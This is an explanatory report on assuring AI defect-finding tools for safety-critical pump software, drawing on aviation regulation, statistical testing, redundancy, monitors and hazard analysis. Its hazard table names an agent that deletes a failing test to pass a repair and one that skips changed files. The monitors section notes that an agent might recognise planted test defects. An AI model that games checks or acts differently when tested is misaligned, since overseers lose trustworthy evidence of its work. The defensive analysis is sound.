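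### Learning assurance in aviation

Aircraft engineers normally gain confidence in software by tracing its code to requirements and testing it against them. They cannot trace a neural network's weights to requirements in the same way, so EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, proposed learning assurance in a 2024 concept paper. Developers have to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network meets its requirements on data it was not trained on. Much of the evidence concerns whether the training data are correct, complete and representative of real use.

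The developer needs a precise description of the conditions in which the network will operate. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, explains that EASA treats this description as a "proxy" for traceability. Engineers cannot trace an output to a rule, but they can check whether the input was within the declared conditions.

For the pump's classifier, the declared conditions might limit its use to C functions of at most 512 tokens that handle network messages. The team would check that the training data included enough hand-written copy loops and enough copies whose callers had already checked the length. It would then test the classifier on a project absent from the training data. Renaming variables or rewording comments in that project should not change the verdicts.

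EASA's concept papers are not binding. The agency published its first regulatory proposal on AI in November 2025. As of September 2026, it had not yet responded to the public comments (Ryan, *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, 2026). A second proposal will adapt the general rules to individual areas of aviation. In June 2026, the agency also released a draft of its next concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning and systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). Industry committees planned to publish a related standard, ED-324/ARP6983, at the end of 2026 (ELISA, *AI-based Tooling*, 2026).

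Most of this work concerns AI that pilots, controllers or maintenance staff use. In a paper for a September conference, EASA (2026) applies to AI tools the usual principle that a tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. According to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a post on the drone-regulation blog 120magl, the November proposal excludes AI verification tools without independent human checks. If that is right, the proposal offers no route to approval for a defect-finding tool whose report of no defects replaces a review. More specific guidance may follow, since Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as a separate part of EASA's plan for 2024 to 2027. ELISA reports that the draft of ISO 22440 has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools.

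In *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications*, Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel (2022) looked for a way to use the existing aircraft standard without waiting for new rules. They treated the trained network as the software's low-level requirements. This is reasonable in one respect, because a network consists of simple arithmetic that a programmer can translate directly into code. Aravantinos and Diehl had assigned that role to the training data, the network's architecture and the learning configuration.

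The approach works for Level D, the least critical level with safety requirements, because DO-178C sets no objectives for low-level requirements there. At higher levels, the developer has to trace the network to broader requirements and show that tests cover it, and the approach solves neither problem. Dmitriev and colleagues consider this tracing practically impossible because people cannot interpret the weights. Code coverage is easy to achieve but nearly meaningless, because in an experiment they cite, one random input ran 100% of a network's code.

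EASA's guidance has a similar limit. EASA will initially exclude machine learning from aircraft functions at the two most critical levels because developers still lack methods for meeting some of the hardest objectives.

Learning assurance is also difficult to apply to a commercial model whose training data are secret. According to mefby, EASA's draft allows ready-made models, including large language models, with strict limits on criticality and a careful evaluation of performance. Even with full access, the intended conditions are harder to describe for code than for a camera. An engineer can specify the light, weather and distances a camera must work in, but there is no agreed list of the code properties that make a defect easy or hard to detect.

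### Statistical demonstration

Nuclear engineers can test a reactor's protection software with many simulated emergencies, chosen at random to represent those that might occur. If the software responds correctly every time, they can calculate an upper limit on its failure rate.

Let p be the unknown probability of failure in one trial. If the trials are independent, the probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The engineers look for the value of p at which such a perfect result would happen only 5% of the time:

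```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n · ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3
p ≈ 3 / n            since ln(1 − p) ≈ −p for small p
```

If a tool completes n trials without a failure, testers can state with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For 300 trials, the limit is about 1%. A tool that failed 1% of the time would have only about a 5% chance of passing all 300.

Demonstrating a failure rate by testing quickly becomes impractical as the required rate falls. Aviation's usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating this would take about three billion hours of failure-free testing, or more than 340,000 years with a single aircraft. A defect finder can meet a much less strict target because it is one check among several.

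A defect finder fails when it misses a defect, so each trial needs a defect that the team already knows about. Scanning 300 ordinary functions without complaints doesn't show that the tool finds defects reliably, since most of them have no defect and nobody would notice if the tool missed one. To get known defects, the team could restore versions of its own code from before each repair, or ask engineers to plant new defects.

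Old defects include only those somebody found, and planted defects may be easier to find than natural mistakes. A small manufacturer may also have too few known defects to show that a tool's miss rate is low. If the tool finds all 40 known defects in a test, the 95% upper confidence limit on its miss rate is still about 7%.

The sample also needs enough defects of each important type. If 290 of the 300 defects are `memcpy` calls and ten are hand-written loops, a tool that finds all 300 could still miss up to 26% of defects in hand-written loops. Near-copies of a defect do not count as separate trials, and neither do 300 runs of an agent on the same defect.

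Most learned tools will not achieve a perfect result. One miss in 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and 30 misses raise it to about 13%. The team can still use this limit to compare the tool with its own human reviewers.

TR 5469, in the text from the Bureau of Indian Standards, says the key assumption of such statistics is that the test data are sufficiently similar to the data in real use. It also suggests testing rare but serious events more often than they occur. The pump's team might therefore include extra dosing-code defects in the test data, but would have to adjust for them before estimating an average miss rate.

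A model update restarts the count because the 300 results came from the old weights, and the new version might miss defects that the old one caught. Repeating an automated test takes little effort, but after several updates the team or its supplier may have tuned the tool to those 300 examples, so the team needs fresh ones. A new kind of code also restarts the count. Results on C message parsers provide no limit on the failure probability for a dosing algorithm or for Rust code. No limit applies to defects that an attacker has designed to escape the tool.

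### Independent channels

Aircraft designers often give a critical function to two or more separate computers, called channels, so that one failure does not disable it. Two reviewers can back each other up in the same way. In the earlier example, each reviewer missed 10% of defects, but because their misses were unrelated, both missed only 1% of defects (0.10 × 0.10).

Reviewers' misses are seldom completely unrelated, because even two people who have never met tend to miss the same difficult defects. Suppose that each reviewer has a 2.5% chance of missing any of 80 easy defects and a 40% chance of missing any of 20 hard ones. On average, each still misses 10 of the 100 defects, but the number that both miss is now 3.25.

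Shared training data can do much more damage. If two models learned from the same public projects, and people had wrongly labelled hand-written copy loops in those projects as safe, both models may miss every such loop.

| Relationship between two reviewers who each miss 10 of 100 defects | Defects that both miss |
|---|---|
| Unrelated misses | 1 |
| Unrelated except that 20 defects are hard for both | 3.25 |
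| Five misses from a shared blind spot, the rest unrelated | 5.3 |
| Identical blind spots | 10 |

Because models share errors in practice, a team should run both reviewers on the same known defects and count how many both miss. If at least one reviewer catches each of 300 defects, their joint miss rate is below about 1% on that kind of code, whether or not their errors are independent.

TR 5469 recommends combining redundancy with diversity, such as different teams, labelling rules, training data or types of AI. Two commercial language models come from different teams but may have learned from much of the same public code. A static analyser has no training data, so it can't get the same blind spot that way, although the people who wrote its rules may also have overlooked copy loops. A human reviewer works differently from both, but reading the tool's comments first makes the reviewer somewhat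 less independent.

### Monitors

A monitor is a separate, usually simpler device that watches a system and switches to a safe alternative if something looks wrong. Like the safety cage described earlier, a monitor that checks only a tool's output cannot catch a defect that the tool missed.

The monitor can check the input instead. A script could send an engineer any function that is in an unfamiliar language or unlike anything in the training data. However, according to the Bureau of Indian Standards text, classifiers often fail silently by giving wrong but confident outputs. The classifier may still miss a copy loop that the monitor treats as ordinary.

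Airport security uses a more direct method. Some X-ray scanners occasionally insert an image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag and record whether the operator notices. The pump's team could similarly plant a known defect in a copy of its code before some scans. This would reveal an agent that had stopped opening certain files, or a supplier that had changed a model without announcing it. The planted defects must resemble real ones closely enough that the agent does not treat them as tests, and the team must keep the altered copy out of the product.

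### Hazard analysis of the tool in use

Chemical engineers developed the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in the 1960s. A group goes through a plant one section at a time and applies guide words such as "no", "more" and "late" to what should happen there. To apply "no" to the flow in a pipe, the group asks what could stop it, what would follow and how anyone would notice. TR 5469 suggests guide words for finding the failure modes of AI systems too. For a defect finder, the group would examine how findings pass between the tool and the engineers.

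| Guide word | What could happen | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| No | The tool reports nothing about the overflow | Keep the tests with overlong names |
| More | Hundreds of false alarms lead engineers to dismiss the real finding | Raise the threshold, or rank findings by risk |
| Part of | The agent reads only some of the changed files | Compare its log with the list of changes |
| As well as | The agent repairs the parser and deletes a failing test | Deny it permission to edit tests |
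| Other than | The report blames the display code | Require a crashing input |
| Late | The finding arrives after the team has approved the release | Block approval until the scan ends |

The group needs to know how the team works, but not the network's weights. In a related method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts go through the parts or steps of a system and work out how each could fail. The Bureau of Indian Standards text recommends applying FMEA to the training process to find sources of bias. A team can do this only for a network it trains itself.

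Both methods work less well on the network's internals. Engineers know that a valve can stick open or closed, and they often know how frequently this happens. A network's weights are not parts with separate ways of failing, so the group can record that the tool may miss a defect but cannot work out from the design which defects it may miss.

### Operating limits

An aircraft's flight manual sets limits on speed, weight and altitude, and the manufacturer's safety evidence applies only within them. A team can write similar limits for its defect finder, such as C code only, functions of at most 512 tokens, one model version and no use on the dosing algorithm. A script should enforce these limits, since engineers in a hurry may forget them.

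An agent's limits also have to cover which actions it may take. Lin and colleagues recommend adding protections as an agent's authority grows, including minimal permissions, isolation from networks and passwords, approval before important actions, and a way to undo changes.

The comparison with aircraft fails when a limit is hard to measure. A pilot can read the airspeed from an instrument, but nothing shows how far a function is from the code on which the tool works well. A function's length and language are easy to check, but a rule that excludes hand-written copy loops needs another program to recognise them, and that program can also make mistakes.

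### Incident reporting

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which pilots, controllers and others report aviation safety problems, including near misses. People who file reports receive some protection from penalties, and airlines and regulators can learn from events in which nobody was hurt.

For a defect finder, a near miss occurs when another check finds a defect in code that the tool had passed. The near-miss report should identify the model version and settings, the function, whether the tool examined it and which check found the defect. Engineers can then change the function step by step to find which feature led the tool to miss the defect, and search for other code with that feature. TR 5469 recommends using reported incidents to extend the set of tests, which would let engineers check for the same failure after the supplier replaced the model.

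Reports of missed defects cannot be used to calculate the tool's miss rate, because they leave out defects that nobody has found. The number of reports may also fall while the pump becomes less safe, because a team that drops its second review will discover fewer of the tool's misses.

Sharing reports of tool weaknesses between companies is riskier than sharing safety reports in aviation. A public report that a popular tool misses certain copy loops would help other manufacturers, but an attacker could also use it to write an overflow that the tool will not flag. Companies could first report such a weakness privately to the supplier, as researchers do with vulnerabilities. But the supplier may need months to retrain the model, and until then customers who do not know about the weakness will keep trusting the tool's clean results.

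### Which methods need explanations?

Statistical demonstration needs no explanations, because it relies only on whether the tool caught each known defect. Counting joint misses, planting defects and restricting an agent's permissions need no explanations either. This evidence therefore does not depend on whether an explanation is correct or convincing.

Explanations can suggest what to test when qualifying tools, analyzing hazards, investigating incidents, setting operating limits and searching for defeaters.

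In aviation, EASA expects any safety-related AI system to be explainable, and distinguishes the explanations developers and investigators need from those a pilot needs during a flight. It also accepts that developers cannot always explain how a system reaches its outputs, and may have to reduce the remaining risk by other means. Such means are easier to find for a development tool than for a system used in flight, because the team can test the code the tool helps produce, prove properties of it or ask another engineer to read it before anyone uses the software.

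Whether an assurance case needs explanations depends on its claims. A team can support the claim "this version misses fewer than 1% of unchecked `memcpy` calls in our C message parsers" by testing it on 300 representative defects and finding no misses. The claim "this model recognises missing length checks in any code" also covers code nobody has sampled. To support it, the team would need a faithful account of what the model responds to, which current explanation methods cannot reliably provide.
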